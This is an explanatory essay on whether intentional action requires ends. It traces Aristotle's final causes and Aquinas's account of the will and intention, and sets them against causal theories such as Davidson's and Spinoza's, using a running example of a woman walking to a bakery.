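# Does Intention Require Ends? Teleological and Causal Accounts of Intentional Action

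## What does it mean to say that an action has an end?

An end is that for the sake of which someone acts or something happens. An agent's end is ordinarily called a goal or purpose. A patient takes medicine for the sake of health, and someone builds a hut for the sake of shelter. Philosophers call an explanation that cites an end teleological, from the Greek *telos*. In English, such explanations usually use "in order to", "for the sake of" or "to", as in "she opened the window to let the smoke out".

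People often explain one another's actions by their ends, as when they say that someone opened a window to clear the smoke. Such explanations rarely seem puzzling until they are compared with those of natural science, which mostly cite what produced a change, as when a window breaks because a stone hit it. The clearing of the smoke did not produce the opening of the window, since it came afterwards, if at all.

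Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, counted ends as causes in their own right and found them in plants and animals as well as in human conduct. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, built an account of the will on that view. Seventeenth-century philosophers, among them Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza, wanted to remove ends from the study of nature, and human action became the hard case. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the desire and belief that supply a person's reason for acting also cause the action, in the ordinary sense of "cause". His opponents hold that no list of such causes can replace an explanation by purposes. Their dispute rests on an older question about whether intention and will require real ends or only mental states that represent ends.

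### A walk to the bakery

Ana walks to the bakery to buy bread. She would be glad to run into a friend who lives opposite. The walk wears down her shoes a little. When she arrives, the bakery is closed.

Buying bread is Ana's end. The wear on her shoes is a mere result, even if she foresaw it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) describes a similar case, a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that the race will wear down his sneakers. The runner also intends to be at the track by nine, so he works out how to get there on time, and that morning the aim guides what he does. He does not look for ways to wear down his sneakers or check during the race how worn they are. Similarly, Ana would take another street if roadworks closed her usual one, but she would do nothing if her shoes turned out tougher than she expected.

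Bratman thinks that if the sneakers were a family heirloom and the runner consciously noted the damage as he ran, we would say that he wore them down intentionally, though he still did not intend to. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house knowing that it is poisoned, and who says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On her definition his answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she goes on to ask whether a man can settle his intentions just by what he says they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats such a poisoning as intentional but not intended. These disagreements are about the word "intentionally" and what people must answer for, and they do not make ruining the sneakers one of the runner's ends.

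The friend is a different matter, because here Ana does have a reason. She would like to see her friend, and she knows that walking to the bakery might bring that about. A person with just that desire and that belief could well set out on just that walk. But in this story Ana did not go for that. Davidson's best-known argument starts from cases of this shape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with a customer named Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda, and he believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, and yet he went because he wanted the haircut. So a list of what Larry wants and believes does not settle what he went for. Something has to connect one of the reasons to the action, and causalists and their opponents disagree about what that is. (Ana could have gone for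 both ends at once. People often do.)

Suppose Ana walks to a shop to buy bread but finds the door closed. She still walked there to buy bread, even though she bought none. An end can therefore explain an action that fails to reach it. Aristotle said that such an action was done "in vain". Ordinary verbs can also describe actions that are never completed. I can be crossing the road even if a car hits me the moment I step off the curb. So an actual purchase of bread cannot explain Ana's walk, since she never made one.

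Ana's ignorance also matters here. According to Anscombe, someone does one thing in order that another should happen only if they treat admitting "but if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If a neighbour tells Ana on the way that the bakery is shut, and she believes it and keeps walking, she may be walking for the exercise or out of stubbornness, but she is no longer walking there to buy bread today.

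### Final causes and ultimate ends

Aristotle's name for the role that bread plays in explaining Ana's walk is "final cause", one of four kinds of cause that he distinguished. His word covers more than the modern English one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains, a cause for Aristotle is what a good answer to a "why" question picks out, and there are several sorts of good answer. The standard illustration is a bronze statue:

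- The material cause is what the thing is made of, here the bronze.
- The formal cause is what the thing is, its essence, which for the statue is the shape that the bronze takes on.
- The efficient cause is the source of the change, and Aristotle located it, more exactly than most readers expect, in the art of bronze-casting that the sculptor has mastered.
- The final cause is that for the sake of which the rest happens: the statue itself, for which the sculptor makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal.

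Only the efficient cause is close to what people now mean by "cause", which is why "final cause" can sound like a superstition. But Aristotle's scheme does not require the bread to act backward in time and pull Ana down the street. On his view, one event can have causes of several kinds, so an account of what set Ana's legs moving does not compete with the answer that she was going to buy bread. Modern philosophers disagree about whether the second answer adds anything.

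"Final" is also misleading because it can suggest the last in a series, but here it comes from the Latin *finis*, meaning "end". Ana wants bread for breakfast, and breakfast so as not to be hungry all morning. Buying bread is a final cause of her walk even though she wants it only for the sake of something further. An ultimate end is one that a person wants for itself and for the sake of which they want everything else. Anscombe's phrase "a final end for a man's actions" means an ultimate end, not just any final cause in Aristotle's sense.

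### Intending, intentionally, and with what intention

Modern philosophers mostly approach ends through the word "intention". Anscombe opened her book by separating three uses of it, and nearly everyone since has kept the division. When Ana says at breakfast "I'm going to buy bread", she expresses an intention for the future. When she later walks down the street, she walks intentionally, and she walks with the intention of buying bread. This third use is the one that names an end.

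Anscombe's first use of "intention" is, strictly, the expression of an intention. Writers often restate it as having an intention, and *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* argues that the difference is more than a quirk of hers. For most purposes the looser version is enough, and the three uses are then intending to do something, doing it intentionally, and the intention with which one does it.

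A person can intend to do something without doing it, and can do something intentionally without any further end. Ana might intend to go out but stay at home because the telephone rings. If she does go, she might hum intentionally on the way and, if asked why, truthfully answer "for no particular reason". Anscombe allowed for such answers, but argued that if people never gave any others, the question "Why?" would have no use and there would be no such thing as intentional action.

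In the opening passage of *Intention*, which Richard Holton reproduces at length in his lecture handout *Anscombe I*, Anscombe argues that the word "intention" is plainly not ambiguous between these three uses. When we feel tempted to speak of different senses, she says, that shows how little we understand the concept. Much later work tries to say what unites the three uses, usually by choosing one and explaining the others through it.

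Whether an action is intentional also depends on how one describes it. In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, he performs one action, which is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. Likewise, if Ana's footsteps wake a dog as she walks to the bakery, her walking there and her waking the dog are, on this view, one action, which is intentional only under the first description.

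"Intentionality" is the property thoughts have of being about something, and it differs from intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) says intentionality is only peripherally connected with intending. Ana's belief that the bakery is open has intentionality because it is about the bakery, though she does not believe it on purpose. The two notions are alike in one way, since Ana can want a loaf that she will never buy, just as thoughts can be about things that do not exist.

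### Four claims about ends

People who say that human action "has ends", or deny it, may have any of four claims in mind.

1. *Ends explain actions.* "To buy bread" is a true and informative answer to the question why Ana walked to the bakery.
2. *Such explanation is irreducible.* To cite an end is not a roundabout way of citing efficient causes, such as the desires and beliefs that produced the movement.
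3. *There are ends in nature apart from minds.* Teeth, say, are for chewing, whether or not anyone ever meant them to be.
4. *Every agent has an ultimate end.* There is something that each person wants for itself and for which that person wants everything else.

Almost everyone accepts that ends explain actions, including philosophers who reject the other claims about ends. The most direct challenge came from people who concluded from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s and 1990s that neural processes cause actions and intentions do not. Most philosophers now think this conclusion rested on faulty concepts and weak evidence.

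One can accept that actions have ends without accepting that explanation by ends is irreducible, as Spinoza did. On his view, to say that being lived in is the final cause of a house means only that a man pictured the conveniences of household life and so had a desire to build one. He wrote that "a cause which is called final is nothing else but human desire", and he held that this desire is really an efficient cause. On this account Ana's purpose still explains her walk, because she thought of bread, wanted some, and was moved by the wanting. Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only if it causes it, although he doubted that anyone could define intentional action in purely causal terms. Aristotle, by contrast, treated all four kinds of cause as basic, and some recent philosophers, including George Wilson, Timothy Cleveland, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon, hold that explanation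 by purposes is a distinct form of explanation.

Whether nature has ends is also a separate question. Spinoza says in *Ethics* that people always act on account of an end, but that "Nature has no end set before it". He traces the mistaken belief in natural ends to the way people act. Because they act for ends, they find eyes useful for seeing and the sun useful for light, and they infer that someone must have arranged these things for them. Ana can go out to buy bread even if rain falls for no purpose. One can also think that "in order to buy bread" cannot be translated into efficient causes and still think that only creatures with minds act in order to do anything. Aristotle did accept natural ends, without requiring a mind behind them. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas holds that things without reason also tend towards ends,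 but as an arrow tends towards its target, because an archer has aimed it. The archer is God, so for Aquinas ends in nature depend on God's mind but not on human minds.

Aquinas also held that there must be an ultimate end, since without one nobody would desire anything. Anscombe criticised what she called the Aristotelian proof of this, but granted that there could be no intentional action without some chains of reasons. Ana buys bread for breakfast, and in the evening she plays the piano because she likes playing it. Each action has an end, but her reasons stop at different points. Both actions may serve some single further end, perhaps happiness, but there is no contradiction in supposing that they do not. The fact that she acts for ends therefore does not imply that there is an ultimate end.

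The second claim presupposes the first, because explanation by ends cannot be irreducible unless there is such explanation. But an ultimate end requires neither irreducibility nor natural ends. A hedonist might hold that everyone wants pleasure for itself and everything else for the sake of pleasure, while also holding that this desire moves people as any efficient cause would and that there are no natural ends.

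## How did Aristotle explain action by its end?

Aristotle's standard example of an end in human conduct is a man who walks for the sake of his health. In the *Physics*, he remarks that when someone asks why the man is walking and we answer "To be healthy", we think we have given the cause. Whatever comes between the man and his health, such as losing weight, purges, drugs and surgical instruments, is also for the sake of health, though some of these are things people do and others are tools.

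Aristotle says that two things can cause each other. Hard work causes fitness by producing it, and fitness causes hard work by being its purpose. This is not circular, because "cause" has a different meaning in each case.

An end is more than the point at which a process stops. Aristotle mocks a poet who wrote of death as the end for which a man was born. Death does come last, but in his view only what is best counts as an end. He adds that it makes no difference whether we speak of a good or an apparent good, so a man can walk for his health on an ankle that needs rest. (Whether every end must seem good is a separate dispute.)

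### The creditor at the market

In the *Physics*, Aristotle describes a man who goes to the market on some errand, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and gets it back. In Aristotle's version the money is a subscription for a feast, but later writers usually call the two men a creditor and his debtor. Aristotle says the man would have gone there for the money if he had known. He may instead have gone to see somebody, avoid somebody, or watch a show.

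On Aristotle's analysis, the man got his money by chance because three things were true together. Collecting a debt is the sort of thing people go to places for, but he did not go there for that. He also does not always or usually go there when he collects payments. If he did, nobody would call the meeting chance.

Some earlier thinkers denied that anything happens by chance. They argued that the man's coming to the market had a definite cause, his wish to buy something. Aristotle accepts that the wish explains why he went, but says it is only incidentally a cause of his getting paid. In the same way, a flute-player may incidentally be the cause of a house, if the builder happens to play the flute. Countless other errands could also have led to the man's being paid. In the next chapter, Aristotle reserves the word "chance" for beings that can choose. A horse that escapes harm by coming to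 a place, without having come for safety, came "spontaneously".

So Aristotle contrasts chance with ends, not with causes. Chance still depends on ends, because a meeting is lucky only if someone could have aimed at it. The example, which Ferenc Huoranszki has brought back into the current debate about causal theories, also shows that an action can bring about something the agent wants even if the agent did not act in order to get it.

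But it does not settle the case of Ana and the friend who lives opposite the bakery. The creditor did not know his debtor would be at the market, and his ignorance is enough to explain why he did not go there for the money. Ana knew she might meet her friend, and wanted to, but still went only for bread. Aristotle says the end was not "a cause present in" the creditor, but he does not say what would have made it one for a person who had both the wish and the knowledge.

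### Ends where nobody plans

In *Physics* II.8 Aristotle argues that nature, too, acts for the sake of something. He first presents a strong objection. Rain falls because rising vapour cools, and the corn then grows, but the rain did not fall for that purpose. The same may be true of teeth. The front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, this arrangement happens to suit eating, and animals with such lucky arrangements survived while the others died out. Empedocles, a philosopher of the previous century, had told a similar story about man-faced oxen that perished.

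Aristotle replies as follows:

1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that results from chance or coincidence does so. Frequent rain in summer is a coincidence, but frequent rain in winter is not.
3. Things of this sort are either coincidental or for an end.
4. So teeth, and natural things like them, are for an end.
5. Everyone agrees, including the opponent, that such things are due to nature.
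6. So there is action for an end in what comes to be by nature.

The argument is weakest in its claim that whatever is not coincidental must be for an end. Eclipses of the moon are no coincidence, yet Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that an eclipse perhaps has no final cause. Michael Ruse quotes the passage in his essay for *Teleology* (2023), a collection edited by László Bernáth and Dániel Kodaj, and answers that an eclipse is not a substance, a thing in its own right, but something that happens to the moon. This protects the doctrine that substances have ends, but the argument then needs a restriction that Aristotle does not state there.

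Winter rain is a harder case, because the argument seems to imply that it does fall for an end. David Furley and David Sedley think Aristotle accepts this and holds that it rains for the sake of the crops. *Aristóteles y la lluvia, una vez más* (2010) replies to them that Aristotle holds no such view in this chapter. Jarosław Olesiak argues in *Necessity and the Physicalist Account in Aristotle's Physics* (2015) that the example cannot count for or against natural ends, because rainfall has no nature of its own.

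The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it would not be a proof even without these problems. The opponent has to explain why teeth so regularly grow in the way the animal needs, and coincidence does not explain this. That is a fair objection to Empedocles, whose account explains which animals survived but not why their young continue to have the same teeth. It has much less force against modern biology, which adds inheritance to survival.

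Aristotle's other arguments in the chapter start from human skill. If a house grew by nature, he says, it would come about by the same steps builders now take, each for the sake of the next. Swallows make nests and spiders make webs without inquiry or deliberation, and plants send their roots down for food. Skill can also fail to reach its end, as when a doctor pours out the wrong dose, and he thinks deformed animals are failures of the same kind in nature.

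Aristotle answers the objection that plants cannot grow for an end because nothing in them deliberates by saying that exercising a skill does not require deliberation either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he argues, the wood would grow into ships by nature. He says nature is most like a doctor who treats himself.

### What moves an animal

Naming the end of a walk does not explain how the walker's legs come to move. Aristotle addresses this problem in *On the Soul* and in a short treatise, *On the Motion of Animals*. By "soul" he means, roughly, the capacities that make a body alive, such as nutrition, perception and thought.

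Aristotle starts with two candidates for what moves an animal, thought and desire. Thought alone is not enough, since a person who knows medicine is not always healing someone. Desire is not always enough either, because people who resist temptation have the desire and don't act on it. But desire can move someone against their own calculations, whereas thought never moves anyone without some desire, since even the wish that goes with careful calculation is a form of desire. In *On the Soul* he concludes that a single capacity, desire, moves animals.

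For Aristotle, the end of an action is the object of desire. He distinguishes what moves something without being moved, what moves something because it is itself moved, and what is only moved. The good that the animal can bring about is the unmoved mover. Desire is the moved mover, since its object moves it and it then moves the animal. The object may be only an apparent good, but it must be something that action can achieve.

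Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), argues that the first mover, strictly speaking, is the animal's awareness of an object, in perception, imagination or thought, rather than the object itself. On this reading, Ana is moved by her awareness of the loaf, not by the loaf on a shelf two streets away. Aristotle's wording supports Corcilius, because he says that the object moves the animal by being grasped in thought or imagination, and he notes that people shudder at a mere idea. Some interpreters treat the external object as the origin, but they then have to explain how an apparent good that does not exist could move anyone. Medieval philosophers built on this when they asked how a future end can explain anything.

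Aristotle explained the rest physiologically. Perceiving something pleasant heats the region around the heart, and perceiving something painful chills it. A gas in that region, which he called connate *pneuma*, then expands or contracts and so pulls on the tendons. He compared the animal to a puppet in which a tiny movement sets off the strings, and to a boat that swings wide when the rudder shifts slightly.

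Corcilius rightly calls the theory an account of the efficient cause of animal movement, such as the movement of Ana's legs. But Aristotle does not think that it leaves ends out. On Corcilius's reading, the body reacts with heat or cold in the way it does because it is by nature a tool for keeping the animal alive, and pleasure, at its most basic, is the perception of something that helps keep the animal alive.

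### A practical syllogism

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares starting to move with drawing a conclusion. In theoretical reasoning, someone who puts two premises together grasps at once what follows. In practical reasoning, the two premises result in an action. One premise concerns the good and the other what is possible. For example, "I want to drink" comes from appetite, "this is drink" comes from perception or thought, and the animal drinks.

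His longest example is about a coat:

1. I need a covering.
2. A coat is a covering.
3. So I need a coat.
4. What I need, I ought to make.
5. So I must make a coat.

Aristotle continues that if there is to be a coat, there must first be something else, B, and for B there must be A. We can take B to be cloth and A to be wool. If the man can get wool now, he does. He reasons back from the coat to the wool, then acts in the reverse order, which is why Aristotle says in *On the Soul* that the last step in thinking is the beginning of the action. The coat is the end that explains each step, because he gets wool for the sake of cloth and wants cloth for the sake of a coat.

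Aristotle says that the conclusion, "I must make a coat", is itself an action. This is odd, since it looks like a thought, and a person could surely have that thought without acting on it. Part of his answer is that the action follows if nothing prevents it. In *On the Soul* he adds that the general premise, that a certain kind of person should do a certain kind of thing, moves people less than the particular one, that this is such a thing and I am such a person. So someone can sincerely hold the general premise and still not act, because he lacks the particular one.

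Readers have traditionally taken these syllogisms as models of deliberation. Corcilius disagrees, and notes that Aristotle never used the term "practical syllogism". He thinks the examples illustrate what triggers movement in both animals and people. When a desire is combined with the perception of something that would satisfy it, the movement follows as promptly as a conclusion follows from its premises. Martha Nussbaum and John Cooper have offered other interpretations.

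The shorter examples support Corcilius. In one, a man thinks "every man ought to walk, I am a man" and walks at once, which would be absurd as deliberation. Aristotle says that nobody dwells on the premise "I am a man". Corcilius accepts that the coat example contains deliberation, but says that in such cases reasoning is how a person comes to see the thing that triggers the desire.

### What kind of thing is a natural end?

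Scholars mostly agree on which views about ends Aristotle did not hold, but they disagree about the view he did hold. Jessica Gelber, in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*, argues that he did not think the future acts on the past, that a god assigns purposes to things, or that natures want anything.

In the 1970s Allan Gotthelf proposed that, for Aristotle, an organism develops for the sake of its mature form when its development realises a potential for that form that cannot be reduced to what earth, water, air and fire would do by themselves. An acorn has such a potential to become an oak, so it grows for the sake of the oak. Critics replied that this turns final causes into efficient causes with a specified result.

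David Charles, one of these critics, takes intentional action as the model. When a person acts, the end is a cause because the person responds to its goodness and to the goodness of the means. Gelber doubts that this account can explain acorns, which do not respond to goodness. She also thinks the charge against Gotthelf is overstated, since Aristotle pairs final and efficient causes and never supposed that efficient causes were aimless.

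The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Aristotle's choice of the art of bronze-casting over the sculptor as a sign that he deliberately left beliefs, desires and intentions out of his model. The comparison with craft may therefore not support Charles, even though craftsmen have minds. Simon Oliver, in *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology* (2013), likewise locates natural ends in a thing's form. An acorn becomes an oak and not a birch because it already has the form of an oak in potential, whereas the form of a bed starts in the carpenter's mind.

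Oliver cites a passage in the *Physics* where Aristotle says that matter desires form, but also one in the *Eudemian Ethics* where he asks how anyone could suppose that lifeless things have appetites. To reconcile them, Oliver proposes that matter always has some form, which directs it to some ends and not to others, with no extra vital force.

Another approach, which avoids the language of purposes, is that of Boris Hennig. In *The Four Causes* (2009), he argues that the final cause of a natural change is the course that such a change takes when it goes as it should. When a beaver bites into a trunk, its biting is a stage of felling a tree, and felling the tree is the best case for that sort of biting. Fire's upward spread has a direction but no end, because there is no limit at which it would be complete.

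Charles thought it a major task to explain the ends of things, such as teeth, through the ends of processes. Hennig says it can be done in one sentence: things have final causes because they are involved, typically or by intention, in processes that have final causes.

Walking typically wears down shoes, but Ana does not walk in order to wear down hers. Hennig can answer that the typical course is a standard, and that a walk that spares the shoes does not fall short of it. But his formula also includes the words "or as a matter of intention", so for human errands it relies on intention and does not explain it.

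Scholars also disagree about whether matter alone could produce the results that Aristotle explains by ends. Susan Sauvé Meyer (1992) cites John Cooper's view that, for Aristotle, the powers of matter are not enough to determine what comes about. Gelber reports that others think matter might be enough to produce the result but would leave its goodness unexplained. The second reading is easier to combine with modern physics. It also fits the example of hard work and fitness, where neither cause makes up for something missing in the other.

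### Human action without natural ends

Much of Aristotle's account of action would stand even if he were wrong about teeth and acorns, and nothing had an end unless a mind gave it one. His examples of the walk for health, the creditor's luck and the making of the coat do not rely on any premise about plants or organs. In *Physics* II.8 he even argues from human action to nature. He takes it as obvious that people build houses for an end, and uses this to persuade the reader that swallows build nests for an end too. If that inference fails, the claim about people is unaffected.

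His theory of desire depends more on natural ends. He explains why thirsty animals go for water by saying that their bodies are made to pursue what preserves them. Without natural ends, there is still a perception, a change in the body and a movement, but something else has to explain why animals mostly desire what is good for them. Natural selection could explain it. All that would then remain of the end in Ana's case is that she sees bread as worth getting, and that this moves her. This is close to Spinoza's view of final causes. An Aristotelian could still insist that the coat-maker's steps belong together only because of the coat, but would need a separate argument for that.

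Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that human life as a whole has a point, which prepares the way for a highest good. He reasons from sculptors and flute-players, and then from eyes, hands and feet. This argument would lose more without natural ends, because he could no longer use the examples from the body. In *Aristotle and Aquinas on the Teleology of Parts and Wholes* (2004), Christopher Martin observes that the craftsman's end depends on conscious people and their society, while the eye is for seeing regardless of what anyone chooses. Martin doubts that either set of examples shows that a whole human being is for anything.

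Hennig would reject the supposition. He argues that an Aristotelian cannot keep efficient causes in nature and drop final ones, because every cause is a cause of something specific, and what it naturally leads to is its final cause. But if that is all a final cause is, people who deny that nature has purposes can accept final causes. It would also explain little about Ana's walk, which leads just as naturally to worn shoes and a closed door as to bread.

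## Why did Aquinas hold that the will always acts for an end?

Aquinas thought that nobody can will anything without having an end. He took the will to be an inclination towards what a person understands as good, and whatever someone inclines to in this way is an end of theirs. He thought that everything we will is an end or a step towards one, just as everything we see has a colour. He also argued that everything that acts, including fire and falling stones, acts for an end. This broader claim is harder to defend, but most of what he says about the will doesn't depend on it.

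Aquinas's main discussion is in the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*. The book consists of "questions", each a group of short articles on one topic. In every article he lists objections to his own view and then answers them.

### The will as rational appetite

By "appetite" Aquinas meant any inclination towards something, not just hunger. In *The Objects of the Will*, he says that every inclination follows from some form, and he sorts appetites by where the form is. Fire rises by natural appetite, because of the form it has. An animal goes after something by sensory appetite, because it has perceived it. People can also go after something because they understand it to be good, and Aquinas calls this rational appetite the will.

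What people can will therefore depends on what they know and believe. A patient can will to have a worthless remedy if she believes in it, but not a treatment she has never heard of. Aquinas requires only that the thing seem good to the person in some way, though some later philosophers deny that even this is necessary.

The will also has a wider range than an animal's appetite. A sheep eats one grass and refuses another, but in *Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas denies that the sheep is choosing, because its nature already inclines it to the grass it eats. Human nature inclines people only to good in general. A patient can see some good in taking a bitter medicine, which may cure her, and some in refusing it, which spares her the taste. Neither option is good in every respect, so neither compels her, and Aquinas concludes that people choose freely.

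### Which actions have ends?

*Man's Ultimate End* counts an action as properly human only if the person is master of it. People are masters of their actions through reason and will, so properly human actions are those that come from a deliberate act of will. Whatever comes from a power does so in a way that suits that power's object, and the object of the will is the end and the good. So all human actions are for an end.

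Aquinas raises the counterexample of a man who strokes his beard while thinking about something else. He replies that this is an act of a man but not a human act, because it does not come from deliberation. In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III*, he suggests that the man has an itch, which comes from a disorder of the bodily fluids. The rubbing then has a kind of end, but the man's reason did not set it. Contemplation and games played for pleasure are not counterexamples either, because they are ends in themselves.

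Aquinas defines a human action only as one that comes from a deliberate act of will, so the definition alone does not establish that every human action has an end. For that he needs his account of what willing is, which someone who thinks that people can will things for no reason will reject. Ana's humming on the way to the bakery is a harder case than the beard, because she hums intentionally and says she does it for no particular reason. Aquinas could say that she hums for pleasure or that she is not attending to it. Perhaps one of these is true in every such case. If neither is, he could still say that humming is its own end, but then we would learn hardly anything about her from being told that she acts for an end.

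### Ana takes her medicine

Suppose Ana falls ill and takes medicine to get well. Aquinas breaks such an action into several steps:

1. Ana sees health as good and wills to have it. She can do this without any idea of how to recover.
2. She intends health. In the question on intention in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that to intend health is to will to have it by means of something else.
3. She deliberates about how to recover and decides to see a physician, who recommends a medicine.
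4. She judges that taking it is the thing to do, and she chooses to take it.
5. She lifts the cup and swallows. Aquinas says that the will "commands" acts like these and other powers carry them out, whereas willing is the will's own act.

On this account, intending an end takes more than wishing for it but does not require a plan. Ana intends health once she is set on reaching it somehow, even if she does not yet know what will cure her. Modern philosophers would add that she intends to take the medicine. Aquinas says that intention is always of an end, but he allows for intermediate ends. On a journey from A to C through B, B is the end of one stretch and the beginning of the next. Taking the medicine is likewise an end for Ana while she is mixing it, and she can intend both to take it and to recover.

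Aquinas held that choice concerns means. A physician acting as such does not choose health, because health is the starting point from which he works out what to do. Someone who has charge of people's souls might treat even health as a matter of choice, and Aquinas quotes St Paul's remark that he is powerful when he is weak. People also choose only what seems possible to them. If Ana would like a cure she knows does not exist, Aquinas would call her attitude a "velleity", an incomplete act of will that amounts to "I would, if I could".

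Aquinas thinks that choice is an act of the will that gets its form from reason. Ana's choice is an act of will because it is a movement towards something good. But she chooses the medicine as a way to health, and she needs reason to connect the two.

Aquinas says that when Ana wills the medicine for the sake of health, she makes only one movement of will. He compares this to seeing a colour and the light on it in a single act of sight. She could have willed health by a separate act before she thought of any remedy. But she cannot will the medicine as a means without also willing health, because health is her reason for willing the medicine.

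This bears on the problem of the friend who lives opposite the bakery. Suppose that Ana's mother has been urging her to take the medicine. Ana would like to please her mother, and she knows that taking it will do so, but she takes it only to get well. Her desires and beliefs would fit either end. In Aquinas's terms, she wills the medicine for the sake of health and does not will it for the sake of pleasing her mother. (She could have willed it for both. He argues that a person can intend two unconnected things at once, since people prefer a thing that serves more purposes.)

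Aristotle had said only that the debt was not a cause present in the creditor who went to the market. Aquinas goes further and says that the end must be present in the act of will by which someone chooses the means. But he does not say what makes Ana's act one of willing the medicine for health when she also sees that it would please her mother. He can answer that she chose it as a way to health, but his explanation then depends entirely on what "as" means.

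### Voluntary action and kinds of action

In *The voluntary and the involuntary*, Aquinas sets two conditions for a voluntary act. It must come from something within the agent, and the agent must have some knowledge of the end. A falling stone meets only the first, since Aquinas thinks it falls by an inner tendency but knows nothing of where it is going. A lion that sees a stag has limited knowledge of the end. It perceives the stag but does not grasp it as an end or its own running as a means, so it chases the stag at once, without deliberating. Aquinas calls the chase voluntary in an imperfect sense.

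If a nurse holds Ana down and pours the medicine into her mouth, Ana does not swallow it voluntarily. But nobody can force her to will it, because willing is by definition an inclination from within. If she takes it only because she is afraid of dying, she still takes it voluntarily, as sailors in a storm voluntarily throw their cargo overboard. Refusing it, or never getting round to it, can be voluntary too. Aquinas's example is a helmsman who stops steering. We attribute the loss of the ship to him if he was able to steer it and it was his job.

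Aquinas also holds that the end determines the kind of action. One man may kill another to uphold justice or to satisfy his anger. These are physically the same kind of act but morally different kinds, and in his view the first is virtuous and the second vicious. A single act has only one immediate end, which determines its kind, though it may have several more distant ones. Ana's immediate end may be to get well, which she may want in order to go back to work.

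Aquinas held this partly because he thought a human act both begins and finishes with its end. It begins with the end because the end moves the person to act, and finishes with it because the person intends to reach it. Health comes last in Ana's treatment but first in her intention, and Aquinas thinks this is enough to make it a cause.

### Could anything act without an end?

Nothing so far concerns agents that have no will. Aquinas counts these as agents too, since he uses the word for anything that brings about a change. In the *Summa Theologiae* and again in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* he argues that they also act for ends:

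1. If an agent did not tend to some definite effect, all results would be indifferent to it.
2. An agent to which all results were indifferent would not do one thing rather than another, and so would not act.
3. But agents do act. Fire heats things, for instance.
4. So every agent tends to some definite effect.
5. The definite effect to which an agent tends is its end.
6. So every agent acts for an end.

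Up to the fourth step, the argument mostly says that causes have specific effects, which few people would deny. There may be exceptions, since on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing determines when an unstable atom decays. But the fifth step matters more. Joseph Rickaby, who translated the chapter as *That every Agent acts to some End*, asks in a footnote what the end of a snowflake's path is. He thinks Aquinas would probably have said that the snowflake was looking for the proper place of water, which is below air and above earth. Rickaby finds a more scientific answer in the chapter itself, that every agent tends to some definite effect. But if that is the answer, saying that the snowflake has an end means only that it lands somewhere definite.

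William of Ockham raised a similar objection in the following century. Pasnau (2020) reports in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages* that Ockham thought the nature of fire was enough to explain why it heats wood and does not cool it. Ockham believed on faith that God has a plan for everything, but he thought that reason alone gives us no grounds for asking what a fire is for, though we can ask this about a person's voluntary actions.

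Aquinas denies that every regular effect is an end. In his physics, air can turn into fire, and the air is always destroyed when it does. Yet he says this destruction is outside the intention of whatever caused the change, because that agent aims at the fire. So he needs a way to tell a thing's end from its regular by-products, just as we need a way to tell Ana's end, the bread, from the wear on her shoes.

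Aquinas could say that an agent's end is whichever of its effects is good. But in one of his arguments that ends are good, he reasons that a thing would not tend to something that did not suit it, and that what suits a thing is good for it. We would have to know what the thing tends to before we could use this argument to find out what is good for it. He could also say that the end is the effect that matches the agent's own power, as heating matches the heat of fire. This is more promising, and he does say that an agent intends an end that corresponds to its power. But it makes "the end of fire" another name for what fire characteristically does.

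Another of Aquinas's arguments, like one of Aristotle's, relies on failure. We blame a physician for not healing, but not a builder, because healing is not the builder's end. So if nature can fail too, it must have ends. An end here is a standard that a thing can fall short of, which is a much richer notion than a definite effect. The argument has some force for animals and plants but little for snowflakes, since a snowflake that melts on the way down has not failed at anything. It therefore cannot support the claim that *every* agent acts for an end.

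The argument from indifference is more plausible when applied to people. Given dry wood and enough air, fire can only burn the wood, but Ana can take the medicine or leave it, so it is reasonable to ask what determined her choice, and her end is a good answer. Similarly, according to Pasnau, Ockham thought Aristotle's arguments for ends were conclusive only for free agents, whose actions are not uniform.

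Even so, ends explain less than the argument requires. Suppose Ana has two identical pills in front of her and takes the one on the left. Her wish to get well explains why she took a pill, but not why she took that one. Aquinas discusses a similar case, a hungry man between two equally appetising portions of food, and replies that nothing stops the man from finding some respect in which one is better. No doubt he can, but he does not have to, since people pick one of two identical things every day without finding any advantage in it. An agent can therefore be indifferent between two results and still bring one about.

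### How can a stone intend anything?

Aquinas says that even fire and stones "intend" ends. In *On the Principles of Nature*, he explains that a natural agent intends an end just by having a natural inclination towards it. He adds that only agents with alternatives need to know their ends, because they have to decide for themselves what to do. He borrows an example from the Persian philosopher Avicenna to show that intending does not require deliberation. A practised guitar player does not deliberate about each pluck, and if he did, there would be gaps between the notes. If even people, who can deliberate, sometimes act for an end without doing so, then natural agents can too.

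The guitar player example is less helpful than it looks, because the player already knows the tune. Aquinas is aware of this difficulty. According to Pasnau, when Aquinas comments on Aristotle's remark that craftsmen do not deliberate, he says they have no need to because they have already deliberated. A stone has never deliberated, so on this view someone else must have deliberated for it.

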